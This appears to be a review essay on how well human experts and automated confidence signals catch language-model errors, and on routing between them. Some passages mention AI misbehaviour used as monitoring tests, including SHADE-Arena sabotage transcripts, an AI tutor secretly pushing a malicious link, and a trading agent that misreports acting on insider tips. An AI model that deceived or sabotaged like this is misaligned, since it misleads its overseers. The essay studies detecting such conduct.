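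Chanda and colleagues warn of passages that are about the right disease or drug but don't prove the answer. That danger is plausible, and it resembles how longer explanations raised lay readers' trust without improving their judgment. But the doctors rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, and nobody varied the passages at random. Doctors who were already wavering may have been more willing to call a passage supportive, in which case the rating would result from the change of mind rather than cause it.

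### Trials of deliberately wrong advice

Planting errors at random gives a cleaner measure of how much wrong advice harms experts' judgments. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

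Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only half of the recommendations in the second group were flawed, so each error must have done more damage than these averages show. If all the damage fell on the three flawed cases, first-choice accuracy there would have been about 62%. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT voluntarily, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

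The clearest figures by experience come from an older study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

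| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy with a good system might not notice that its junior staff were relying on it. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of those mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged trust.

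That study did not use a language model, and its suggestions came without explanations. A persuasive explanation might widen or narrow the gap between junior and senior doctors. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had broadly similar benefits for radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience, but that comparison covers all cases, not just those where GPT-4 was wrong.

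One trial suggests that automated signals can flag some errors that doctors miss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average verdict of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

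### What the separate studies imply

Chanda and colleagues' ratings can be roughly compared with token probability. Three doctors rated the passages for each of 192 questions. If we count an answer as flagged when most of the doctors found no supporting passage, they flagged 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) and 25 of 168 right ones (15%). At the same 15% false-alarm rate on the licensing exam, token probability would catch about 71% of GPT-4o's errors and 64% of Llama 3.1 70B's, assuming, as before, that the scores follow a bell curve.

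That is only weak evidence that the automated signal does better. There were only 24 wrong answers, so the doctors' true hit rate could plausibly be from 35% to 72%. The questions and models also differed, and Chanda and colleagues had told the doctors to judge the passages, not whether the answer was correct.

Disagreement with an expert's own answer can also flag a possible model error, but this signal becomes less useful as models improve. The dermatology system was right on 87.5% of the questions and the unaided doctors on 71%. When a doctor's first answer differed from the system's, the system was right at least 65% of the time. Flagging every disagreement would therefore have produced more false alarms than correct flags.

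Rein and colleagues, who published the GPQA set of science questions in 2023, reported that people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they had web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Knowing the field helped much more than being able to search. But because the experts got only 65% right, their disagreement would be a poor way to flag wrong answers from a model that now does better.

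Many studies can't measure how well experts spot wrong answers because they treat the experts' judgments as correct. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six models checked medical summaries for invented details, and their agreement with radiologists was only 0.37 to 0.55. The study counts each disagreement as the model's mistake, but the radiologists may have made some of the mistakes, given how often the two doctors reading clinical notes disagreed.

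Wrong answers may also be harder for experts to spot in medicine, since a doctor reading a written case can't quickly test the answer. A programmer can run code, and a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. Experts in those fields could do much better than doctors if they take the time to check, though an automated system can run the same checks.

### What each kind of check costs

Calculating token probability takes almost no extra computation once a model has answered. Ahmed and colleagues' model checks took an average of 1.6 seconds per note. At that speed, ten extra samples would take 16 seconds in sequence, or less in parallel. A model that reasons at length would be slower.

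Expert time is much more expensive:

| Task | Time per item |
|---|---|
| Answering a dermatology exam question, rating the sources and revising the answer | 75–113 seconds (estimated) |
| Editing an AI-drafted clinical note | 4.5 minutes |
| Working through a diagnostic case | about 9 minutes |

The first figure comes from Chanda and colleagues' estimate of 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions. The second comes from *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, and the third from a trial published in 2024 and cited in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. None of these figures isolates the time needed to decide whether an answer is wrong, which could be shorter. Checking can even take longer than doing the work from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of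 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own.

Ahmed and colleagues spent about $100 on model use for their full evaluation, so one pass over the 925 notes cost at most about 11 cents per note. At an assumed wage of $120 an hour, a doctor earns that in about three seconds.

Letting a cheaper automated signal choose which answers an expert reads saves the expert time but leaves some errors unread. Suppose GPT-4o answers 1,000 exam questions and gets 110 wrong. A doctor who spends 90 seconds on each answer needs 25 hours to check them all. At the threshold above, token probability would flag about 283 answers, including 96 of the errors, and the doctor could check these in about seven hours. The doctor would never see the other 14 errors, and would probably miss some of the 96 as well.

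## Do people and automated signals miss the same errors?

People and language models get the same questions wrong more often than they would by chance, but each also gets some right that the other gets wrong. It is less clear whether readers and confidence signals miss the same wrong answers. Most studies compare people's own answers with a model's, and few check whether readers doubt the same model answers that a signal flags.

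Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers. A confidence signal flags 120 of them, and readers catch 80. The number they catch together depends on how far their misses overlap, which a correlation can measure:

correlation = (b − m₁m₂) ÷ √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of wrong answers that each judge misses, and b is the share that both miss. The formula is a rearrangement of the one Gorbett and colleagues used for pairs of models. The signal misses 40% of wrong answers and readers miss 60%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 24% of wrong answers (0.4 × 0.6).

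| Correlation of misses | Caught by the signal | Added by readers | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (readers catch nothing the signal missed) | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 120 | 18 | 138 |
| 0 (independent) | 120 | 32 | 152 |
| −1 (readers catch everything the signal missed) | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The readers are equally good in every row. If weaker readers caught only 40 errors, but the signal had missed all 40, the combined total would be 160. That is higher than the total with the better readers in the independent case, so overlap can matter more than average skill.

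A low correlation doesn't prove that readers have any skill, though. Readers who flagged 40% of all answers at random would also catch 32 more errors, but they would flag 40% of the correct answers.

### People's answers and a model's answers

Xu and colleagues' benchmark gives the broadest comparison, with 1,886 items. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and Xu and colleagues took its most common answer and the average confidence it stated for that answer. Three to five people also answered each item and rated their own confidence. They were lay people, not experts. The combined analysis leaves out one set of short factual questions, because the model got 98% of them right. Of the remaining 1,586 items, the researchers used 40% to tune their methods and 952 to test them:

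| Task | People (majority vote) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (is the assistant's behavior suspicious?) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
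| SHADE-Arena (same question) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (same question) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so even someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on only about 78% of them. If the 8.9% holds for the test items, people were right on 29% of the items that the model got wrong, compared with 50% of all items. That gives a correlation of about 0.29 between the model's errors and people's. Some of this correlation comes from pooling easy and hard tasks, since almost everyone fails Humanity's Last Exam and most people do well on Hidden Agenda, so the overlap could be smaller within a single task.

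Xu and colleagues then tried routing, choosing either the people's answer or the model's for each item. Their rules compared the model's confidence with a threshold, with people's confidence, or with both. The best rules raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct items out of 952. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

Routing failed partly because the items with low model confidence were mostly hard for everyone. On the 122 test items where the model was least confident, individual people were right 43.5% of the time on the items the model got right and 19.3% on the items it got wrong. On the three sets of transcripts about suspicious behavior, the model's confidence was no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

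Showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, helped mainly where the model was already right:

| Accuracy of individual people | Unaided | With the model's top two answers | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (not significant) |

When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Based on these figures, the correlation between people being right and the model being right rose from about 0.26 to 0.36. People became more accurate overall, but their remaining errors overlapped more with the model's, which makes people less useful as a check on it.

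In another approach, GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure of without seeing a complete answer. The model then assembled the final answer. This helped with questions that combine several separate facts, but overall accuracy on the least certain items was 26%, slightly below the 28% that people achieved unaided. The approach failed on every test transcript about suspicious behavior. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about gardening, the tutor's supposed subject, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

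### Where people's errors differ from models'

Xu and colleagues read the disagreements and found patterns in three tasks. In FACTS Search, all 12 items that people got right and the model got wrong needed only one fact, such as the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better when a question required chaining facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. In Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts to manipulate the user socially, such as coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links.

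SHADE-Arena looks like the best opportunity for combining human and model judgments because the two disagreed on 60% of its transcripts, though much of that disagreement may be guesswork. People noticed familiar kinds of fraud, and the model noticed sabotage hidden in routine steps. But people were right on roughly half of the transcripts that the model misjudged, which is no better than flipping a coin. About two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would have been more accurate than either people or the model.

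Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) offer a useful analogy in *Can You Trust What You See?*, which gave people and models the same task of detecting fake photographs. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods and receipts, and used six image generators to produce 1,200 fake counterparts. Four models judged every image, and 136 people without specialist training judged 20 each.

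The models tended to be right or wrong on the same images as one another, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, but their correlations with people were only 0.26 to 0.34. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with 9.9% expected from independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar contrast in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

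People were right and most of the models wrong on 18.8% of the images, the reverse was true on 10.4%, and both were wrong on 15.2%. These shares imply that people were right on 55% of the images that the models got wrong and 84% of those they got right. People could therefore correct many of the models' errors, but they were much less reliable on the images where those errors occurred.

One fake photograph showed burnt toast served with fresh diced tomatoes. All four models called it real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural textures and lighting. A participant rejected it because "nobody would plate it together with normal tomatoes". The models did better on real receipts. People called 51% of these fake, sometimes because of creases normal in printed paper, while no model called any real photograph fake.

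The low correlation between people and models may overstate how different their judgments are. On average, fewer than two people judged each fake that anyone saw, so the human results depended heavily on luck, which lowers the correlation. The models also called an image fake only when the evidence was very strong. When the researchers combined each model's verdict and confidence into a single score, three of the four models ranked fakes above real photographs better than people did (0.75 to 0.81, against 0.69). With a looser threshold, the models might have caught many of the fakes that only people caught, though they would probably also have flagged some real photographs.

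### Comparing doubts item by item

None of this shows whether readers and confidence signals flag the same wrong answers. A model can give a wrong answer with low token probabilities, in which case the signal catches the error. The right test would record, for each wrong answer in a set, whether the signal flagged it and whether readers did. Steyvers and colleagues collected both kinds of score on the same answers, but the AUROCs they report don't show which errors the readers and the signal each missed.

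Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, came closer to an answer by comparing human and model uncertainty question by question. One of their datasets has 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered. They measured people's uncertainty by how widely their answers varied across the options and how long they took to respond. They computed model uncertainty from the token probabilities of 30 open models with at most 13 billion parameters each.

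On multiple-choice questions, the correlations between people's uncertainty and the models' were mostly positive but weak to moderate. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the highest was 0.32. A probe trained to predict people's uncertainty from the same model's activations reached about 0.6, so the activations contained more information about which questions people find hard than the token probabilities did. When people and models wrote their own answers, there was almost no correlation. The answer format may not be the reason, because response time was the only measure of people's uncertainty on those questions, and it had also correlated poorly with the models' uncertainty on multiple-choice questions.

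Moore and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, matched people's uncertainty less well than models without that training. Readers and automated signals may therefore catch different errors. But the study measured people's doubts about questions, not about a model's answers, and two sets of doubts can be uncorrelated because one of them is noise.

What people find hard and what models find hard may also differ more when models reason for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. A probe estimated how hard each problem was for GPT-OSS-20B. The correlation between the probe's estimates and the students' scores fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.45 at the highest. Some of that fall may be noise, because the probe became less accurate.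 Still, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did at every setting. A reader who doubts only the answers to problems that look hard would therefore miss some of the model's errors.

### Errors that escape both

The errors most likely to escape both judges are confident, fluent statements of something that many people believe. For the signals there is direct evidence. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied between samples. They tested each kind against right answers, using four open models and two sets of questions, on science and trivia. These are the averages:

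| AUROC | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy fell below 0.5 because the repeated errors never varied, while some correct answers did. Probes did best, but they also became less accurate. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. The errors that remain as models grow may therefore be harder to detect with these signals.

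Combining two automated signals catches more errors, but not all of them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, the sampled answers all appeared to agree in meaning for 39% to 99% of wrong answers. Token probabilities caught some of these errors, but 21% to 56% of them had less token uncertainty than a typical right answer on which the samples agreed. Neither signal would have flagged those errors without also flagging many right answers.

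The 99% figure for summaries of financial texts probably exaggerates the problem, because the program grouped answers by overall similarity, which can put two long summaries in the same group even if they differ in one number. A finer measure of similarity reached an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's summaries, where standard semantic entropy was no better than guessing.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that a model can give a wrong answer with high probability and low semantic entropy even when it has the right knowledge. Hu and colleagues found much the same.

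Readers may miss the same errors as automated signals because models learn from text that people wrote. Tan, Sun and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that common misconceptions in the training data cause some repeated errors. A reader who shares the misconception has no reason to object. People and models can also share errors of reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found everyday problems where changing a single word raised or lowered the accuracy of both people and models.

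How often both judges miss a popular falsehood is unknown. Readers do catch some, as Nahar and colleagues' experiment with TruthfulQA questions showed.

In real conversations, users rarely object to errors. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 79% of the conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no sign of a problem. One common type of invisible failure, which they call the confidence trap, is a confident wrong answer that the user accepts.

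But a user who doesn't object may still have noticed the error. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they had no chance to object later. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of noticing 50% of the failures. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. No user could reply to the new answers, so the finding that most failures were invisible is weak evidence about whether people notice newer models' errors.

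Putting these findings together with the earlier experiments suggests a rough division of errors. It is an inference from separate studies, since none of them tested all four kinds on both judges:

| Kind of error | Confidence signal | Reader without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail that changes between samples, such as a dissertation title | Usually catches it | Usually misses it |
| False claim copied from the prompt, such as a made-up election winner | Often misses it | Catches it if they know the facts |
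| Something that conflicts with everyday experience, such as the burnt toast | May miss it | May catch it |
| Popular falsehood that the model repeats in every sample | Usually misses it | Misses it if they believe it too |

When a wrong answer repeats a popular falsehood, adding a reader's judgment to a confidence signal helps only if the reader already knows the claim is false. The fact-checker's success on Hu and colleagues' questions about similar scientists suggests that looking up the claim is more promising.

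## Does combining human and automated judgment beat the better of the two?

Combining human and automated judgment can beat the better of the two, but the gains so far are small. In the main studies, the combination ranged from slightly worse than the better one alone to about four percentage points better. People and models make different enough mistakes that a perfect combination would gain much more, but it is hard to know whose answer to use for each question.

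Most of these studies use routing, where each item gets either the people's answer or the model's. Sending an item to people amounts to flagging the model's answer as doubtful, so routing also tests whether combining a confidence signal with human judgment works better than using either alone.

### How routing works

A typical study has four steps:

1. Collect both judgments for every item, along with a confidence score for each. People don't see the model's answer.
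2. Calibrate the scores on a set of training items with known answers. Without this step, a person's "80%" and a model's "80%" may mean quite different things.
3. Try many thresholds on the training items and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.
4. Apply that threshold to new items. If the model's confidence is above it, the model's answer stands. Otherwise the people's answer replaces it.

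Xu and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and their best routing rules gained only 0.4 percentage points. The best of 101 thresholds will look good on the training items partly by luck, so testing on new items matters.

Some rules also use people's confidence. One picks whichever side is more confident, and another picks people only if they are confident and the model is not. Whatever the rule, the result depends on two quantities:

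routed accuracy = model's accuracy + corrections − new errors

Corrections are the share of items where the rule replaces a wrong model answer with a right human one. New errors are the share where it replaces a right model answer with a wrong human one.

### The ceiling

An oracle router is an imaginary rule that picks the right answer whenever either side has it. No real rule can do better, so its accuracy is the ceiling for routing. Suppose people and a model answer the same 100 questions:

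| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 50 | 20 |
| Model wrong | 12 | 18 |

The model is right on 70 of 100 questions and people are right on 62. The oracle router, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, misses only the 18 questions that both get wrong, so the ceiling is 82%. A real rule might send 25 questions to people, including 8 of the 12 that only people get right and 5 of the 20 that only the model gets right. Its accuracy would be 70 + 8 − 5 = 73%.

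In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) consider an oracle that picks the correct judgment whenever the human and the automated signal disagree. They show that its gain over the more accurate of the two always equals the share of cases that only the less accurate one gets right, here 12 points.

The ceiling can be misleadingly high because it counts lucky guesses. If the questions had two options and coin flips replaced the people's answers, the flips would be right on about half of the model's 30 errors, and the ceiling would be about 85%. No real rule could gain accuracy from the coin flips, because nothing distinguishes the questions where they happen to be right.

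### A gain on fact-checking

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the clearest success. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes and gave a verdict. Its confidence signal was self-consistency. Separately, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences, giving each about five or six ratings.

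The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the people's majority vote on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.) The routing rule used the people's vote whenever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, which was the case for 280 sentences. The figures for the other sentences follow from the published ones:

| Accuracy | AI confidence 62% or lower (280 sentences) | Higher AI confidence (1,638 sentences) | All 1,918 |
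|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 92% | 87.7% |
| People (majority vote) | 71.3% | 82% | 80.6% |
| Routed | 71.3% | 92% | 89.3% |

The AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on sentences where it had low confidence than on the rest, while people's accuracy was about 11 points lower. This made people 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences. Those were only 15% of all sentences, so using people's judgments for them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly.

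Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain is probably a little overstated. But a range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so luck in choosing this one is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Evidence without a verdict

Could the AI also help people with the sentences it was unsure about? Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of about 70 people, alongside a group that had none. Three of the ten groups show the pattern. These are the accuracies of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

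| What raters saw | All | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Raters also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. This over-reliance persisted despite several warnings that the AI could be mistaken and, in a further experiment, a bonus for accurate ratings.

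Search results with selected quotes were the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, and they did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. A likely reason is that the AI can find a useful web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, but raters who see only the page can draw their own. Search results without selected quotes made almost no difference, and neither did a "debate" in which the AI argued for both verdicts. Raters may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as the next longest kind of help.

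The study tested nine kinds of help, so one positive result (p = 0.023) isn't strong evidence by itself. In a follow-up, Jain and colleagues gave the evidence to 264 people and took majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which raised routed accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%.

Part of that increase probably came from practice rather than the evidence, because the follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before. A later round supports this explanation. By then, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Routing still helped, but the evidence no longer did:

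| Routed accuracy in the later round | |
|---|---|
| People without help | 90.3% |
| People with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

In this round, raters who saw all the help, including the AI's confidence, were right on 70.0% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 74.1% for raters without help. The raters may have improved through practice, or the better ones may have been more likely to return. Help designed for beginners can hold back more skilled raters, so a team that relies on it would need to keep testing it.

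### Eight tasks, little gain

Shi and colleagues ran a larger and more varied test in the summer of 2026. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, with three people judging each item in each condition. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The eight tasks came from areas relevant to AI safety. The researchers chose them partly because a test model got less than 70% right, which left room for people to help.

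The people's most common answer was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet's was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so choosing between the two answers could be right on at most 78.0%. That looks promising, since a router that always picked the right answer when either had it would eliminate more than a third of Sonnet's errors.

Real routers achieved almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal, calibration method and pairing of people with a model, and for each one they used the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even with that advantage, the routed answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people or the model alone. That baseline is hard to beat, because the better side was also picked with hindsight.

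The results by task are more informative than the average. These are for Sonnet and people without help, on test items only. The rule estimates each side's chance of being right from both confidence scores and picks the higher:

| Task | Sonnet | People | Routed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS) | 81.2% | 80.4% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 72.8% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 83.7% |
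| Should a household robot do this task? (SafeAgentBench) | 78.3% | 84.7% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Is this AI message deceptive? (Liar's Bench) | 46.6% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
| Which reply did a user prefer? (Attune) | 53.4% | 46.1% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 49.2% | 39.9% | 47.1% | 60.5% |
| Is this AI agent's behavior suspicious? (SHADE-Arena) | 68.9% | about 61% | 69.8% | 84.9% |
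| When should groups be treated differently? (Diff-Aware) | 84.5% | 37.9% | 79.3% | 91.4% |
| All test items | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

Across all test items, routing beat Sonnet by 0.9 points before rounding, a small but statistically clear gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the two tasks about facts and culture. On facts to look up, the task most like Jain and colleagues' fact-checking, routing gained 5 points, half of the available gain.

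On the robot tasks, the routing rule did worse than relying on people alone, because Sonnet accepted many unsafe tasks that people refused and the rule mostly kept Sonnet's answer. Using people for the robot tasks and Sonnet for everything else would have been right on about 68% of all items, the same as the router. This requires knowing in advance that people judge robot tasks better, but a few training questions might be enough to find that out.

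### Where the routers went wrong

Consistent errors were one obstacle. On 39 unsafe robot tasks where people were right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, so a rule based on self-consistency kept Sonnet's answer. Across the three tasks about safety and deception, this rule and two others based on the content of the question all missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available. On the other five tasks, all three rules missed only 3% to 4%.

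Some fitted rules almost always chose the same source. For Gemini and people, the rule used in the table above always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. For Sonnet and people, it chose the people's answer in 83 more cases than a plain comparison of confidence did. Those 83 choices corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

Shi and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to read each question and decide whether people or AI should answer it. They told the model what strengths Xu and colleagues had found in people and in AI, such as people's ability to notice social manipulation. Assigning questions this way did no better than using the AI alone, so those strengths apparently didn't carry over to the new tasks.

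Probes and other signals that need access to a model's weights didn't solve the problem either. On the open model Qwen 3.5 9B, no routing method consistently beat the better of human and automated judgment. One probe, trained directly on examples of when people had been right and the model wrong, chose people for 96% of questions, so it differed little from using people alone.

Part of the ceiling was probably unreachable. Several tasks had only two possible answers, so people corrected some of the models' errors by luck. A few of the reference answers are also doubtful, and a wrong one can make a sound judgment look like an error or an unsound one look like a correction. In one transcript, the AI agent had leaked data, as the model's answer stated, but the reference answer was that its behavior wasn't suspicious. In the task about preferred replies, raters didn't see the earlier conversation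 that the original user had in mind.

### Help that made people agree with the model

Shi and colleagues also adapted the two kinds of help that Xu and colleagues tried. People saw either up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order with a short reason for each, or a question that Gemini had split into parts, filling in the answers it was confident about.

| People's accuracy | No help | With help |
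|---|---|---|
| All items, candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items, parts filled in by Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became much less likely to be right where the model was wrong. With the candidate answers, they could correct Sonnet on only about 7% of all items instead of 12.7%, which lowers the ceiling from 78% to about 72%.

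One question was about an AI trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly. According to the reference answer, the message was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips. All three people who answered without help agreed. Three others, who saw both possible answers with Sonnet's reasons, all called the message deceptive, though less confidently than the first group. The model's confidence was low enough for a router to send this question to people, but only the first group's answers would have corrected the model's error.

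When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from its list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the task about preferred replies. Gemini's help left people little to do, since it filled in 96% of the parts on the cultural questions.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. The models that gave help also couldn't search the web, while those in the accuracy comparison could for the factual and cultural questions. The lack of search may be why Sonnet's candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points on facts they had to look up. Still, Jain and colleagues found the same effect when they divided a single pool of raters into groups, which makes it more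 likely that the help itself caused it.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results are closer than their headline figures. Compared with the AI alone, routing with unaided people gained 1.6 points in the fact-checking study and 0.9 points across Shi and colleagues' eight tasks with Sonnet. The −0.3 figure comes from comparing routing with either people or the AI, whichever did better on each task, giving small tasks as much weight as large ones, and including people who had help. Routing still seems to work better for fact-checking than for most of the other tasks. Calibration, discrimination and overlap could each explain why.

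Calibration makes little difference with one task and one threshold, because rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, but it matters more with several tasks. Shi and colleagues fitted one calibration for all tasks, which reduced the overall calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within single tasks was still 0.14 to 0.18. A confidence of 80% therefore corresponded to different accuracy on different tasks, and a shared threshold sent people too many items from some tasks and too few from others. Calibrating each task separately might help, but Xu and colleagues fitted separate thresholds for most of their tasks and still gained almost nothing.

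**Discrimination** differed more clearly. In the fact-checking study, the sentences below the threshold included about 47% of the AI's errors and 10% of its correct verdicts. If the scores for errors and correct verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. At the same 10% false-alarm rate, they would catch about 34% and 27% of the errors. The number of samples may partly explain the difference. Jain and colleagues' AI rater produced an average of 33 usable samples per sentence, while Shi and colleagues drew five, which gives self-consistency only a few possible values. Agreement among the people was an even weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.64.

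Combining human and automated judgment helps only if the model's errors are found and people do better than the model on the items they receive. Xu and colleagues found that people did no better, because most items with low model confidence were hard for people too.

Overlapping errors were not the main obstacle in Shi and colleagues' study, at least when people worked without help. People's errors correlated with the models' errors at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Pairing either model with people also gave a higher ceiling (78% to 79%) than pairing the two models (75%), even though people were less accurate than either model. Jain and colleagues don't report how often people and the AI were wrong on the same sentences, so the two studies can't be compared directly on this.

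Weaker discrimination therefore seems the best of the three explanations, with poor calibration across tasks adding to it. The type of task probably matters as well. Jain and colleagues' raters could look things up when the AI was unsure, and a web search can settle a factual question but not which of two replies a stranger preferred.

### When people have the last word

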